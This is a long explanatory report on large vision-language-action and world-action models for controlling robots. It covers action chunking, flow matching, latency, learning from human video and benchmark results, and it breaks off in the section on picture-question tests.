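# Large models that see, hear and control robots: the evidence and the outlook to the end of 2029

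## Robots, large models and what general control would require

A foundation model is a large neural network that developers train on broad data and then use or adapt for many tasks. The best-known ones began as text predictors. Most now also accept images, video and sound, some operate computers, and since 2023 researchers have trained versions that output robot movements. This raises the question of whether one such model could become a general controller, or "control brain", for many kinds of machine, such as arms on a factory bench, carts in a warehouse and humanoids in a home.

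Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph on the field, defines its subject as artificial systems that "perceive, model, and act upon the physical world through continuous feedback". This feedback distinguishes controlling a robot from answering questions, because a robot's mistakes, unlike a chatbot's, change its physical surroundings. A robot that knocks over a glass then faces a different task and has to continue from there.

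### Tokens, words and pictures

Language models work on tokens, which are short pieces of text. Google's *Understand and count tokens*, a guide for software developers, puts a token at about four characters, so that 100 tokens make 60 to 80 English words. A short word such as "cat" can be a single token, while long words break into several. From the tokens so far, the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. Software picks one of the likely candidates, adds it to the end and runs the network again. Driess, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *PaLM-E*, write the probability of a whole text as a product of such steps:

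p(w₁, …, wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

Each w is a token, and the bar means "given". Training adjusts the network until it assigns a high probability to real text. A prompt is the beginning of a text, supplied by the user.

The network can take in pictures because it computes with vectors, which are lists of numbers of fixed length. Its first step replaces every token with a vector. A second network, the encoder, can turn an image into a series of vectors of the same length, which join the vectors for words in the sequence. A PaLM-E prompt can therefore include two photographs in the middle of a question about what happened between them. Sound becomes tokens too. Google counts a small image as 258 tokens, about as much as 150 to 200 words of text, a second of video as 263 and a second of audio as 32. A minute of video therefore takes almost 16,000 tokens. Such large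 token counts are one reason most robot models work only from the current camera images, as Kadam and Parsa (2026) point out in *Vision-Language-Action Models*.

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and answers in text. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a VLM trained further on robot data so that it outputs movements.

### What a robot needs from its controller

A robot's motors need numerical commands many times a second. For an arm, a command may state how far the gripper should move and turn and how wide it should open. A wheeled base needs speeds, and a humanoid needs a target for each of several dozen joints. A particular robot body, with its joints, sensors and hands, is called an embodiment. Embodiment matters because the numbers that close one robot's gripper may be an invalid command on another robot, or may move its elbow.

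The International Federation of Robotics (IFR, 2026) counted a record 5 million industrial robots in operation in 2025, with more than 600,000 installed that year. IFR's *Focusing on High-End Precision Manufacturing to Explore New Pathways* repeats the standard definition of an industrial robot as a "reprogrammable multipurpose manipulator". In practice, each robot does one job at a time. An engineer specifies the positions and their order, and the factory makes sure that each part arrives in the same place. When the job changes, someone writes a new program. A kitchen table lacks this consistency because the plates are in different places after every meal.

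Learning from examples reduced the programming robots needed, but each system still worked only in a narrow range of conditions. In teleoperation, a person steers the robot remotely while a computer records the images and commands, and a network then learns to imitate the recordings. Until recently, Kadam and Parsa write, researchers trained a separate network for each robot, task and environment, on datasets several orders of magnitude smaller than those used for language models. Figure, which builds humanoids and sells an alternative to this approach, says in *Helix* that each new skill once took hundreds of demonstrations. In zero-shot performance, by contrast, a robot succeeds without any training on the task, place or body used in the test.

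### Three layers and a kitchen table

Suppose someone asks a humanoid robot to clear the kitchen table, which holds plates for the dishwasher, scraps for the bin and a vase that should stay. Many current robots divide such work among three programs that run at very different speeds. *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes this arrangement as common and gives the layers their usual names, System 2, System 1 and System 0.

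System 2 is a slow VLM that plans. It takes in the request and the camera images and outputs the next step, such as putting the top plate in the dishwasher. General knowledge matters most at this level, because a vase's shape doesn't show that the robot should leave it alone. The planner can take a second or more, since the plan changes only when a step ends or goes wrong.

System 1, usually a vision-language-action model (VLA), turns the step into movement. *Introducing Helix 02*, Figure's account of its own robot, describes a System 1 that reads cameras in the head and palms, touch sensors in the fingertips and the state of every joint. It outputs targets for the whole body 200 times a second. If the plate starts to slide, System 1 has to correct the grip without waiting for a new plan.

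System 0 is the whole-body controller, which keeps the robot upright while it carries out those targets. Lifting a stack of plates shifts the robot's weight, and a step towards the dishwasher changes what the hands can reach, so the arms and legs constrain each other. Engineers used to avoid this problem by having the robot walk, stop, steady itself, reach, grasp and walk again in a fixed sequence. Figure replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code with a small network that issues motor commands 1,000 times a second. The network receives the positions of the joints and the motion of the body, but no images or words.

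The connection between layers can be narrow. In *HANDOFF* (2026), a system for the 29-joint Unitree G1 humanoid, the layers above the controller direct it with only ten numbers: three for walking and turning speed, one for body height and three for the position of each wrist. The VLM runs once every ten seconds, the controller 50 times a second and the loop that drives the joints 500 times a second, so the controller issues about 500 commands between VLM outputs. A new model is easy to attach because any planner that can produce the ten numbers can steer the robot, but none of those numbers describes individual fingers.

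Not every robot has all three layers. An arm on a bench does not need to balance, and Huh and colleagues drop the middle layer by letting the general-purpose model GPT Astra call ready-made skills. A claim that a model "controls a robot" can therefore mean anything from choosing the next chore to moving every joint.

### From planning in words to movements as tokens

The three systems that set the pattern all came from Google. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) describes SayCan, which used a language model only as a planner. A language model may respond to a request for help with a spilled drink by suggesting a vacuum cleaner, even if the room has none. The researchers therefore drew up 551 short skills, such as finding a sponge, and had the model score these instead of writing freely. For each skill, SayCan multiplied the language model's probability that the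 skill was a sensible next step by the probability that it would succeed from the robot's current position, which came from a network trained on robot attempts. In an invented example with no sponge in view, picking one up might score 0.6 for sense and 0.1 for feasibility, giving 0.06, while finding one might score 0.3 and 0.9, giving 0.27, so the robot would look for a sponge first.

On 101 instructions in a mock kitchen, where the skills had also been trained, SayCan chose a correct sequence 84% of the time and completed it 74% of the time. In a real office kitchen the figures were 81% and 60%, so planning declined less than execution. The gap was wider on tasks with drawers, where all 21 plans were correct but the robot completed only a third of them. When Ahn and colleagues used a weaker language model, completion in the mock kitchen fell to 61%, an early sign that progress in language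 models could carry over to robots.

SayCan's language model received only text. PaLM-E, a model with 562 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), also took in camera images and estimates of the robot's state through encoders. It still produced a plan in words, and separate low-level networks with a small stock of skills carried out each step. The model could then use new images to revise the plan. Driess and colleagues found that the model did better on robot tasks when trained on web data and several robot tasks together than when trained on each task alone.

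*RT-2* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2023) trained existing VLMs to output robot movements as tokens, as they do words. It represented each command to a robot arm as eight numbers: one to end the task, three for the change in the gripper's position, three for its rotation and one for its opening. The team divided the range of each movement into 256 equal bins and used the bin's number as a token. If the arm could move 10 centimetres either way in one step, each bin would be about 0.8 millimetres wide. The output for picking up a chocolate bar might begin with "1 128 124 136 121 158 111 255". The training data combined demonstrations collected with 13 robots over 17 months in an office kitchen with the VLMs' original web data, which the team included so that the models would keep their general knowledge.

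In about 6,000 trials, RT-2 did no better than its small predecessor RT-1 on familiar tasks, but succeeded about twice as often with unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and rooms. It could place a can on a particular icon or pick a rock to use as a hammer, though its robot data included neither task. However, the largest version ran in a data centre and produced only one to three commands a second. The robot also learned no new motions from the web data, but could apply the ones it already had to new things. Kadam and Parsa recount that later developers added separate networks that generate a smooth sequence of movements at once, pooled data from many types of robot and from video of people, and in some cases started from video generators instead of language models.

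### Six requirements

*Gemini Robotics brings AI into the physical world* (Parada, 2025) lists three qualities that a useful robot model needs: generality, interactivity and dexterity. It also covers different robot bodies and safety. A controller for many kinds of robot needs endurance as well, which brings the requirements to six. Generality has to be defined so that a test can show when a model lacks it.

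1. Follow new instructions in new places. A person asks for a clear table in their own words, in a kitchen that contributed nothing to the training data. Good tests vary the wording, the objects and the room separately, since a model may cope with one change and fail on another.
2. Do new tasks by recombining skills. A robot that has learned to grasp, wipe and open drawers should be able to set a table even if nobody has demonstrated it. New objects alone are not enough here, as RT-2 showed; the sequence of motions has to be new.
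3. Transfer to new bodies. The figure to ask for is the amount of new robot data. Zero-shot transfer, an hour of teleoperation and a thousand hours of it are very different achievements.
4. Act in time. The right correction is useless once the plate has hit the floor. Testers can measure the delay between image and movement on the robot's actual hardware, and can use objects that move.
5. Work for hours without intervention, meaning without a person who helps, resets the robot or takes over.
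6. Stay safe around people. Parada distinguishes low-level protection, such as avoiding collisions and limiting contact forces, from recognizing that an action is unsafe in its context. A knife left at the table's edge involves no collision at all, but matters if there is a toddler in the room.

Working for hours without failure is harder than short demonstrations suggest, because small risks add up over many steps. Suppose a robot attempts one step every ten seconds, each with a 99% chance of success, and cannot recover from a mistake. An hour has 360 steps, so the chance of getting through it without a failure is 0.99³⁶⁰, or about 3%. At 99.9% per step, the chance is about 70% for an hour but only 6% for an eight-hour shift. If the robot can recover, a failed step need not end the task. *Towards Agentic Robots* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that long tasks depend on tracking progress,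 revising the plan and recovering from failures, and that VLAs alone do not do this consistently. In its example, a robot pulls on a drawer, then uses a new image to decide whether to reach inside or pull again.

A robot can meet some of these requirements without meeting the others. A conventional factory arm works fast enough, runs for hours and is safe behind its fence, but it cannot follow new instructions. The list leaves out dexterity because it determines how hard the tasks are. Stacking plates and threading a needle can test the same six abilities at different levels of difficulty.

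The question is how many of these requirements one model could meet, and how fully, between December 2026 and December 2029. Three years is a long time in this field, given that RT-2 appeared in July 2023, less than three and a half years before that period begins.

Several kinds of evidence bear on the answer. Analysing a robot model's design can show what it rules out, such as reacting faster than the network runs, but not how well the model performs. Tests of seeing, hearing and computer use measure abilities that a planner needs, but they involve no contact or force. Experiments with more data and larger models reveal trends that may not continue. Having a general-purpose model control a robot zero-shot shows how far broad training goes without robot data.

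Trials on physical robots give the most direct evidence on the first four requirements, but they often involve few attempts and tasks that the developers picked. Audits of the tests can show whether a high score reflects ability or familiarity with the test scenes. Field use in factories, in homes and on roads is the best source on long hours of operation and the consequences of failures, but companies largely control what the public learns from it. Safety tests can expose dangerous behavior but cannot prove its absence. Forecasts also cover money, manufacturing and regulation, which no laboratory experiment does, and their reliability depends on the forecasters' record and the precision of their questions.

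## How a pretrained model is made to produce movement

RT-2 produced only one to three commands a second, partly because it generated every movement token by token, like a sentence. The robot arms in more recent experiments take between 15 and 50 commands a second. Much of the design work since 2023 has aimed to reach these higher rates while keeping what the model learned from the web.

### From camera image to action chunk

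A standard VLA has two parts. The backbone is the large pretrained VLM, which supplies knowledge of images and language. The action expert, or action head, is a smaller network that turns the backbone's internal features into motor commands. For each decision the model receives the current camera images, the instruction and the robot's own state, mainly the positions of its joints. Kadam and Parsa write the model as a probability:

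π(Aₜ | Iₜ, ℓₜ, qₜ), where Aₜ = [aₜ, aₜ₊₁, …, aₜ₊ₕ₋₁]

I stands for the images, ℓ for the instruction and q for the joint positions. A is an action chunk, a short sequence of h future commands that the model produces in one go.

*ScaleVLA* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot model with an unusually large backbone of 552 billion parameters. A vision encoder turns the camera images into tokens, and the first half of the backbone processes them together with the instruction. The backbone stops there, before producing any text. Each token is now a vector of 5,120 numbers, which an adapter reduces to 2,048. The action expert then produces a chunk of 16 or 30 commands. It is a 32-layer transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Some of its layers relate the planned commands to one another and to the robot's state, while others draw on the backbone's features. Because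 the backbone passes on vectors instead of words, it can convey the exact tilt of a cup without describing it.

Producing commands in chunks saves computation because the backbone runs once for the whole chunk. It also limits compounding error, in which a small mistake puts the gripper slightly off the demonstrated path, so the next image is slightly unfamiliar and another mistake becomes more likely. With fewer decisions, there are fewer chances for this to happen. But the last commands in a chunk depend on an image that is already out of date.

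### Movements as tokens

OpenVLA, an open model with 7 billion parameters trained on 970,000 recorded robot episodes, kept RT-2's method of dividing each movement into bins. According to Kadam and Parsa, it runs about six times a second on one high-end gaming graphics card. Bins become impractical for chunks because, at RT-2's eight tokens per command, a chunk of 30 commands takes 240 tokens, and the network has to run once for each token. Most of that computation is wasted, since a command barely differs from the one a fiftieth of a second earlier.

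FAST, a later method, compresses the chunk first. It uses the discrete cosine transform, which JPEG also uses, to rewrite a sequence of numbers as a sum of slow and fast waves. A smooth reaching movement consists almost entirely of slow waves, so a few numbers describe it well and the rest can be dropped. Models that output these compressed tokens matched the performance of the continuous methods described below and trained up to five times faster.

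A model can also output commands without tokens. OpenVLA-OFT, a modified OpenVLA, outputs all the commands in a chunk at once as ordinary numbers and is trained to minimize their absolute difference from the demonstration. On LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks, this and related changes raised average success from 76.5% to 97.1% and made the model 26 times faster. Predicting a single best number works well when the demonstrations agree but can fail badly when they differ.

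### Left or right around a cup

Suppose a cup stands between the gripper and a sponge. In half of the demonstrations the arm passes 10 centimetres to the left of the cup, and in the other half 10 centimetres to the right. If training penalizes the squared error, the network does best by predicting the average offset of zero, and the arm drives into the cup. Penalizing the absolute error is hardly better, because every value between the two paths scores the same. Tokens avoid the problem because the network can give the left and right bins a probability of 50% each, and software picks one.

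Flow matching gives continuous movements the same freedom. Training takes a demonstrated chunk A, a chunk of random noise e of the same size and a random number t between 0 and 1, and mixes them:

x = (1 − t)e + tA

At t = 0 the mixture is pure noise, and at t = 1 it is the demonstration. The network receives x, t, the backbone's features and the robot's state. It learns to predict A − e, the direction from the noise to the demonstration, by minimizing squared error. To produce a movement, the model starts from fresh noise and takes a few steps in the predicted direction (four in ScaleVLA).

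Suppose the movement is in one dimension, the demonstrated movement is 6 centimetres and the noise is −2. At t = 0.25 the mixture is 0.75 × (−2) + 0.25 × 6 = 0, and the correct prediction is 6 − (−2) = 8. To generate the movement, the model starts at −2 and takes four steps of 8 ÷ 4 = 2, passing through 0, 2 and 4 to reach 6.

With the cup, a given x could have come from more than one demonstration, so the network learns the average direction for that x. This average is (m − x)/(1 − t), where m is the average of the demonstrated movements that could have produced x, weighted by how likely each is to have produced it. The table shows how one starting point, 5 centimetres to the right, moves when the noise has a standard deviation of 10 centimetres. Distances are in centimetres, and right is positive.

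| t | Position x | Average m | Predicted direction | Next position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00 | 0.00 | −5.0 | 3.75 |
| 0.25 | 3.75 | 1.65 | −2.8 | 3.05 |
| 0.5 | 3.05 | 5.44 | 4.8 | 4.25 |
| 0.75 | 4.25 | 10.00 | 23.0 | 10.00 |

At first the noise contains no information about the side, so the prediction points to the middle. By the third step, a position on the right is much more likely to come from a right-hand demonstration, and the movement ends 10 centimetres to the right. A start 5 centimetres to the left would end 10 centimetres to the left, so the random start determines the side. A single full-length step from 5 would have used only the first prediction, −5, and ended at zero, where the cup is.

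A real chunk contains hundreds of numbers, for example 30 commands for each of 14 joints. The action expert refines them together, so the whole path can go around one side of an obstacle. Every refinement step reuses the same backbone features, so only the smaller action expert has to run repeatedly. π0, a model from the company Physical Intelligence, combined a VLM with a flow-matching action expert in 2024. Kadam and Parsa call this design the current default among leading systems.

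### Protecting the backbone's knowledge

Attaching a new action expert can harm the backbone. Training adjusts a network with gradients, which measure how a small change to each parameter would change the error. A new expert starts with random parameters, so its early errors are large and have little to do with how well the backbone interprets images. If gradients from these errors reach the backbone, they can overwrite what it learned from the web. Kadam and Parsa note that this also slows training.

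The simplest protection is to freeze the backbone. Yu and colleagues did this with ScaleVLA, which also let them compute the backbone's features once and reuse them throughout training. However, a frozen backbone cannot learn to represent details that matter to a robot but rarely appear in captions, such as the exact gap between a finger and a handle.

Knowledge insulation is a compromise that blocks the action expert's gradients from reaching the backbone, while training the backbone to predict the same movements as discrete tokens. The backbone adapts to robot data through token prediction, the kind of task it was built for, and the expert learns to turn the resulting features into smooth motion. Developers haven't settled on how much of the backbone to train. NVIDIA kept the backbone of its GR00T N1.5 model frozen, then unfroze the top four layers in N1.6.

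Web knowledge helps more on some tests than on others. When Physical Intelligence removed web data from the training of π0.5, a successor to π0, the robot did worse mainly with objects that were missing from the robot data. The effect on overall success in unfamiliar homes was not statistically significant, and data from other robots and other places mattered more.

### Memory

Most VLAs use only the current images, which don't show whether the robot has already salted the soup and put the salt back. Including earlier frames adds many tokens and can also lead the network to continue its last movement instead of responding to the scene, because an arm that has been moving left in a demonstration usually continues left.

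MemER, one of the systems that Kadam and Parsa review, handles memory outside the fast control loop. A VLM that runs about once a second picks out important frames, stores a small selection and gives a second model its next instruction in words. This was enough for tasks that required remembering events from several minutes earlier. Robots that navigate depend more on memory because they need to know where they have been. Five of the seven navigation models in the survey's main comparison add past frames or extra views to their inputs.

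### The time available for each chunk

At 50 commands a second, a chunk of 30 commands lasts 0.6 seconds, so the next chunk has to arrive before then to avoid a pause. In the simplest arrangement, the robot finishes a chunk, takes a new image and waits for the next chunk. ScaleVLA took a median of 384 milliseconds per chunk on a physical robot. A robot that waited this long between 0.6-second chunks would stand still almost 40% of the time.

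Asynchronous execution avoids the pause by computing the next chunk while the robot carries out the current one. By the time the new chunk is ready, its first commands are out of date. In simulation ScaleVLA took 216 milliseconds, during which a robot at 50 commands a second performs about 11 commands, so the controller has to skip that many in the new chunk. A chunk based on an image from time 0 covers the period up to 0.6 seconds. If the model computes one chunk at a time, two computations have to fit into that period, so each can take at most 0.3 seconds. At 216 milliseconds each, the second finishes at 0.432 seconds, which is soon enough. At 384 milliseconds each, it would finish at 0.768 seconds, after the commands had run out.

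A second difficulty appears where chunks meet. If the old chunk passes the cup on the left and the new one, starting from different noise, passes it on the right, the arm jerks at the switch. Real-time chunking prevents this by starting the new chunk with commands from the old one. π0 takes 73 milliseconds to generate a chunk, during which the robot performs about four commands at 50 a second. The method keeps those four unchanged and generates the other 26 to continue smoothly from them. It works with existing flow-matching models without retraining, as Kadam and Parsa explain.

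A robot can move smoothly and still react slowly. If a plate slips just after the camera takes an image, the model responds only after it finishes the current computation and one more. Each computation takes 384 milliseconds, so the response can take up to 0.77 seconds, while a plate falls from a table to the floor in about 0.4 seconds. General-purpose models that reason in text before they act, such as GPT-6 Astra, are even slower.

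### On the robot or in a data centre

The large backbones rarely run on the robot's embedded computer. In Kadam and Parsa's comparison, every model with reported hardware uses a desktop or data-centre processor, or a cloud service. Embedded computers appear only in systems that divide the work, where they run a small part of the model.

Running a model off the robot adds little delay if the connection is good. π0 takes 73 milliseconds to compute a chunk of actions on board and 86 over Wi-Fi. Google's Gemini Robotics runs its backbone in the cloud in under 160 milliseconds, and a small network on the robot turns the backbone's features into commands. The total delay is about 250 milliseconds, but the robot still carries out 50 commands a second because each chunk contains many commands.

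The risk is a slow or broken connection. AsyncVLA, a navigation system, combines a remote VLA with a small network on the robot that corrects the VLA's output using newer images. It tolerates delays of up to six seconds, and among pedestrians it reached its goal without a collision in 85% of trials. A wheeled robot can slow down while it waits, which is harder for an arm holding a full glass. SmolVLA instead reduces the entire model to 450 million parameters so it can run on consumer hardware. By contrast, ScaleVLA runs on four data-centre processors, far more than a mobile robot could carry.

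### Movements from predicted video

World-action models start from a video generator instead of a VLM. They predict future video together with, or before, the movements that would produce it. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (Ye, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes one such model, NVIDIA's DreamZero, and explains the reasoning behind the approach. VLMs learn mostly from still images and text. A VLA such as RT-2 can therefore apply familiar motions to new things, but it cannot untie a shoelace if no robot demonstration included that. A caption may mention that someone unties a shoelace without describing how the lace slides and the knot loosens. A network that predicts the next frames has to reproduce those motions, and every second of video gives it new examples. Video is also far more plentiful than robot recordings. However, it leaves some things out. For example, a gentle grip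 on a mug can look the same as one that is about to break it.

DreamZero's design divides the problem in two:

p(video, movements | past frames, instruction) = p(video | past frames, instruction) × p(movements | video)

The second factor is inverse dynamics. If one frame shows the gripper 10 centimetres from a handle and the next shows it at 8, the command in between must have moved it 2 centimetres. This relation depends on the robot's body and very little on the task, so it should take less robot data to learn than a complete skill. DreamZero trains one network for both factors with flow matching, which refines noisy frames and noisy movements together. After each chunk, the system replaces the predicted frames with real camera images so that errors in the video do not build up.

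Generating video takes a great deal of computation. DreamZero has 14 billion parameters, and a straightforward version took 16 refinement steps and 5.7 seconds to produce a chunk lasting 1.6 seconds. Ye and colleagues split the work between two processors, reused results from earlier steps and stored numbers with less precision. They also trained the model to predict finished movements from video that is still noisy, so it could generate them in one step. Together these changes reduced the time to about 150 milliseconds, or seven chunks a second, on two of NVIDIA's GB200 data-centre processors. In a test of clearing a table, the four-step version completed 83% of the work on average, compared with 74% for the specially trained one-step version and 52% for a single step without that training. The team acknowledges that VLAs can run more than 20 times a second on consumer graphics cards.

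Some later models need less computation. *ResWAM* (2026) reports a world-action model that takes 92 milliseconds per chunk and uses about a quarter of the computation of π0.5, and 65 to 77 times less computation than three earlier models built on video generators. Some VLAs also borrow from this approach. π0.7, for instance, receives pictures of intermediate goals from a small world model.

### DreamZero against VLAs

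Ye and colleagues recorded about 500 hours of teleoperation on the AgiBot G1, a wheeled robot with two arms, at 22 sites, including homes, shops and offices. They chose variety over repetition. Recordings averaged more than four minutes and about 42 subtasks. They then trained DreamZero and two VLAs, GR00T N1.6 and π0.5, on this data. They trained two versions of each VLA, one starting from a plain VLM and the other from a model its developers had already trained on thousands of hours of robot data.

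The tests used new places and new objects, and were scored by task progress, which gives partial credit. Each model made 80 attempts at ten kinds of task that the training data included and 80 at ten that it did not, among them ironing and untying shoelaces. On the included tasks, DreamZero scored 62.2% and the best VLA 27.4%. On the others, the scores were 39.5% and 16.3%. The VLAs often reached for an object and tried to grasp it regardless of the instruction. DreamZero's failures usually came from a wrong predicted video, which the robot then followed accurately.

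These results look better than a count of complete successes would because they include partial credit. On a second robot, a single Franka arm, DreamZero scored 49% for progress on unseen tasks but completed only 9 of 40 attempts (22.5%). GR00T N1.6 completed 5 and π0.5 completed 3. DreamZero led on both robots, but a general controller would need a far higher completion rate.

The comparison may also have put VLAs at a disadvantage. In smaller versions of the experiment, VLAs that started from a plain VLM scored zero even on easy tasks such as picking up fruit. Kadam and Parsa list other VLAs that developers trained on 100 to 500 hours of robot data, so the zero may partly reflect a training method that suited DreamZero better. DreamZero's performance also depended on data variety and model size. Its score on easy tasks fell from 50% to 33% when the training data was repetitive, and to 21%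 when its video generator had 5 billion parameters instead of 14 billion.

Two further trials tested transfer between bodies. In the first, DreamZero's progress on nine of the unseen tasks rose from 38.3% to 54.3% after the team added 12 minutes of video of people doing them, without data on their movements. With 20 minutes of video from another robot, it rose to 55.4%. The standard errors are between 7.6 and 10.4 points, so these gains could still be partly chance. In the second trial, 30 minutes of data were enough for the model to control a new two-armed robot, the YAM, and to follow instructions about objects absent from that data, such as pumpkins and teddy bears. The YAM and the original robot both have two arms with simple grippers, so this transfer is easier than one from an arm to a humanoid hand.

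### Whether the robot has to generate the video

A robot could skip the slow step of generating video if most of the benefit came from training on video. *Fast-WAM* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested this by comparing several versions of one model. All but one learned to predict video during training, but the Fast-WAM version produced movements directly from the current image. On RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated test with 50 two-armed tasks, it succeeded in 91.8% of attempts, compared with 91.3% for the version that generated video first and 90.6% for the version that generated video alongside the movements. The version trained without video prediction succeeded in 83.8%. Fast-WAM took 190 milliseconds per chunk of movements, less than a quarter of the time taken by models that generated video.

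These tests were close to the training data, which included 25,000 demonstrations in randomized scenes. *iWAM* (Kapoor, Mark and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison in unfamiliar surroundings and found a large difference. Both designs were trained on DROID, a dataset of 95,000 recordings from 564 scenes, and each was given 60 attempts on a physical arm at three new tasks. The version that generated video succeeded in 80.0% of attempts and the Fast-WAM design in 13.3%. In simulation the figures were 96.7% and 9.2%, with π0.5 at 65.0%. When the task was to put three blocks in a bowl, the Fast-WAM design placed at least one in 80% of attempts but never all three. Generating video of the future therefore seems very useful in new scenes, where a general controller would need it, but unnecessary in familiar ones.

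Kapoor and colleagues also found a way to avoid most of the delay. A single step of ordinary flow matching fails here, as in the cup example, because it yields the average of all possible futures. They therefore trained the video model to predict the average direction over the whole path. From 5 centimetres to the right of the cup, that direction is +5, and one step arrives at 10. Their model, iWAM, runs the video network once and passes its internal features to the action expert, without generating the full video. It succeeded in 85.0% of attempts on the physical arm, with about one-sixth the delay of the version that generates video.

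The model in *Flex-π* (2026) can work with or without generating video. On simulated tasks with altered conditions, generating video helped when the instruction, the layout or the robot's starting position changed, but hurt when the camera, lighting or background changed, probably because those changes make the predicted video less accurate.

### What human video adds

*OpenWAM* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is an open toolkit that lets researchers change one part of a world-action model at a time. In simulation, the team's models did better when the action expert had its own parameters, when it could use the predicted video and when the system refined video and movements in step. Larger video generators helped, though one with 14 billion parameters scored only 1.4 points higher than one with 5 billion. The team then trained a model on about 6,400 hours of human and robot recordings.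 To combine data from different bodies, they described every command with 80 numbers: 34 for each arm and its hand, and 12 in reserve for parts such as wheels. A robot uses only the numbers that apply to it. Pretraining on this data helped mainly in unfamiliar scenes.

Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Open-HumanWAM*, went much further with human data, assembling 50,000 hours of egocentric video, recorded from the viewpoint of the person doing the task. They treated each hand as a gripper. Seven numbers describe the wrist's position and orientation, and the distance between thumb and index finger determines how far the gripper is open. They pretrained models on different amounts of this video, from 100 to 50,000 hours, then trained each model on the RoboTwin tasks with 50 robot demonstrations per task, all in plain scenes.

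In one series, where the model's movements did not depend on predicted video, success with new backgrounds rose from 25.2% after 100 hours of human video to 58.1% after 10,000. Each tenfold increase added about 16 points. In a second series, the model generated video first, and success rose from 49.1% after 100 hours to 73.2% after 50,000. In familiar plain scenes, it stayed between 87% and 89% whatever the amount of human video. The second series' better results are consistent with iWAM's, although that series also described movements differently.

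An experiment by Ma and colleagues weakens the case for learning physics by watching. They pretrained models on the same 1,000 hours of video, with and without training them to predict the person's hand movements. Success with new backgrounds was 13.0% with video alone and 34.8% when half of the video also had hand-movement targets. More training on video alone hardly helped. DreamZero did improve from video without recorded movements, but that video showed the test tasks, and the model continued to train on robot movements at the same time.

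On physical robots, the gains varied widely. When the researchers changed the tablecloth and lighting, a model that had learned four tasks from robot demonstrations alone succeeded in 2.5% of attempts, while one pretrained on the 50,000 hours of human video succeeded in 67.5%. The gain was smaller when Ma and colleagues tested another model, which also receives a picture of the desired result, on 20 tasks it had not been trained on. It succeeded in 20.0% of attempts after training on 14,600 hours of robot data, and adding 45,900 hours of human data raised this to 30.5%. Scores also varied by benchmark. The model trained on all 50,000 hours of human video scored 92.1% on RoboTwin's plain scenes after robot training, but 14.2% on RoboDojo, another robot benchmark.

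### Comparisons that favour neither design

In *EgoStudy*, Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a VLA and a world-action model on the same human and robot recordings, then on the same simulated kitchen tasks. When trained with all of the roughly 1,850 hours of human video, the VLA succeeded in 43.8% of 240 attempts at the kitchen tasks and the world-action model in 45.4%, a difference of four attempts. The world-action model's backbone was also much larger, with 14 billion parameters against the VLA's 4 billion. On held-out robot recordings, the world-action model predicted movements better when human video was scarce, but the VLA improved more as the amount increased. The kitchen test used tasks from the final training stage, so it did not measure performance on new tasks, where world-action models are supposed to have their greatest advantage.

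The best models of the two designs also score similarly on the standard simulated tests. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% for a world-action model on LIBERO-Plus, which changes the lighting, camera, layout and other features of the LIBERO tasks. The model scored 2.1 points more than π0.5 without π0.5's large-scale robot pretraining. On RoboTwin, *Flex-π* reports 94.6% for its model and 93.9% for the best VLA, which had 76 times as much pretraining data. Needing less data may be a greater advantage of world-action models than scoring higher. Not every published score is comparable. *Elucidating the Design Space of End-to-end Latent Representation Learning* (2026) excluded one world-action model from its LIBERO-Plus results because the developers had trained it on the test's altered scenes.

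Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?*, argue that the usual comparison between VLAs and world-action models mixes up separate choices. The two differ in their backbones, in whether training includes predicting the future, and in what they compute when they run. The researchers kept future prediction in training but removed image generation. During training, a small extra network takes the features of the current frame, a compact numerical description of it, and predicts the features of a later frame. The researchers discard this network after training, so it adds no computation when the robot runs.

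On 1,506 altered LIBERO-Plus tasks, a model with an image-generator backbone succeeded in 65.3% of attempts when trained to generate the future image, and in 80.0% when trained to predict that image's features instead. A model with a VLM backbone, also trained to predict features, succeeded in 81.1%. The two models also differ in architecture, so the last two figures don't establish which kind of pretraining is better. The VLM-based model's result does show that, at least in simulation, a VLA can learn from recorded future images without a video generator.

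## Tests of seeing, hearing and using a computer

Developers test general-purpose models on pictures, recordings and software before anyone connects them to a robot. These tests are mostly relevant to a robot's planner. Computer-use tests come closest to robotics because the model has to act, look at the result and act again, often hundreds of times.

### Questions about pictures

Google released the test ERQA (Embodied Reasoning Question Answering) with its first Gemini Robotics models in 2025. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), a report by Google DeepMind's robotics team, describes embodied reasoning as the grasp of space, time, cause and effect that a robot needs. LLM Stats, a website that collects test scores, describes ERQA as 400 multiple-choice questions about images. They cover spatial relations, paths of movement, choice of action, the state of objects, and scenes shown from several cameras.

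In an invented example of such a question, a picture shows a gripper above a mug lying on its side, with the handle pointing away from the camera. The model must choose whether the gripper should move away from the camera, towards it, to the left or straight down to reach the handle. To answer, the model has to recognize the mug and also work out from a flat picture where the handle is in three dimensions.

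The leading models of 2025 got about 60% of ERQA right. In October 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon for Robotics* (Rao, 2026) reported 87% for Google's new model. The table also gives scores on ERQA+, a harder test from FlagEval, an evaluation project at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence.

| Model | ERQA | ERQA+ |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57.3% | 35.1% |
| GPT-5 | 59.3% | 45.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.0% | 57.3% |
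| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | – |

The number of wrong answers fell from 136 with Gemini 3 Pro to 52 with Gemini 4 Argon. The comparison is approximate because test conditions vary. For example, LLM Stats lists GPT-5 at 65.7%, which is 26 more correct answers than in FlagEval's table.

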